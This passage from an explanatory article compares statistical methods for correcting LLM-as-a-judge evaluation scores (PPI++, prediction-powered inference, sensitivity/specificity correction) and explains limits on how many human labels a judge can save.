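The lenient judge adds almost no information to the 200 labels, but with PPI++ it doesn't make the estimate worse. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar contrast on real comparisons between models. The correction formula gave intervals 76 to 96 points wide, which are almost uninformative, while the original prediction-powered method gave intervals 35 to 44 points wide. PPI++ intervals were about a third as wide as the formula's.

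### When the labels come from another model

Unlike prediction-powered inference, the correction formula lets a developer reuse old labels even if the labelled answers have a different base rate, provided that the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Suppose the labelled answers come from an older model that is right 90% of the time. The lenient judge gives that model 93.9%, which is 3.9 points too high. Prediction-powered inference would subtract 3.9 points from the new model's 87.6%, giving 83.7%, far from its true score of 60%.

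But the judge's error rates may also change from one model to another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* shows what can happen, using answers to MMLU-Pro questions by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, with a *J* (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) of 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. These are the estimates of Gemma's lead:

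| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw scores | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction formula, shared error rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction formula, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

With shared error rates, the formula made a wrong result worse. Applying one pair of rates to both models divides the gap between their reported scores by *J*, so if the judge ranks the models in the wrong order, the correction can only exaggerate the mistake. Here, dividing −12.7 by Qwen's 0.38 gives about −33.

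Only PPI++ put Gemma ahead, but its estimate was three times too large. With a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, the estimate was almost the same, at +13.7. With judges this weak, PPI++ relies mainly on the human marks, so an unrepresentative labelled sample is a likely cause of the overestimate.

The paper recommends measuring *J* separately for each model before sharing error rates, much as Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each pair of judge and model. This check uses some of the labels that sharing was meant to save, and the shared correction can still be wrong when the check finds no clear difference. In mathematics, Mistral Large's *J* didn't differ clearly between the two models, whose true scores were only 0.3 points apart, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

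Error rates can differ between kinds of answer as well as between models. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a method that includes the judge's error rates in the estimate and can use different rates for different groups of answers.

### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much any method of this kind can gain from a judge. They assume that people mark a random sample of the model's answers and that the method must be right on average whatever the judge's errors look like. If *r* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true marks, and the judge marks an unlimited number of answers, each human label can do the work of at most:

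1 / (1 − *r*²) labels

For the lenient judge and the model with a true score of 60%, *r* is 0.31, so 200 labels combined with the judge's verdicts give an estimate as precise as about 222 labels alone.

The paper's main result is that a judge can save at most half the labels when it is no more accurate than the model it grades. The judge's accuracy is the share of its verdicts that are right, and the model's is the share of its answers that are right.

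A judge that is no more accurate than the model it grades makes at least as many mistakes as the model does. Suppose that the model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the judge grades 90 of the 100 answers correctly. The judge is most useful if all 10 of its mistakes are rejections of right answers. It then rejects 10 right answers and 10 wrong ones, so a rejected answer is as likely to be right as wrong. In this case, each label is as useful as 1.8 labels would be without the judge. If all 10 mistakes are acceptances of wrong answers, the judge accepts every answer and saves no labels.

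Dorner and colleagues found that the savings were usually smaller in practice. On MMLU and MT-Bench, using a judge saved more than half the labels only when one of the best models of the time graded a much weaker one. Developers releasing a new model may face the opposite situation, in which the model is better than any available judge. The limit need not apply to a judge that has the answer key, but human labels are also less necessary when a key exists.

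The limit doesn't apply to the correction formula when a developer reuses error rates measured on earlier models. This can require no new labels, but it assumes that the judge has the same error rates on the new model's answers, and checking that assumption requires labels for those answers.
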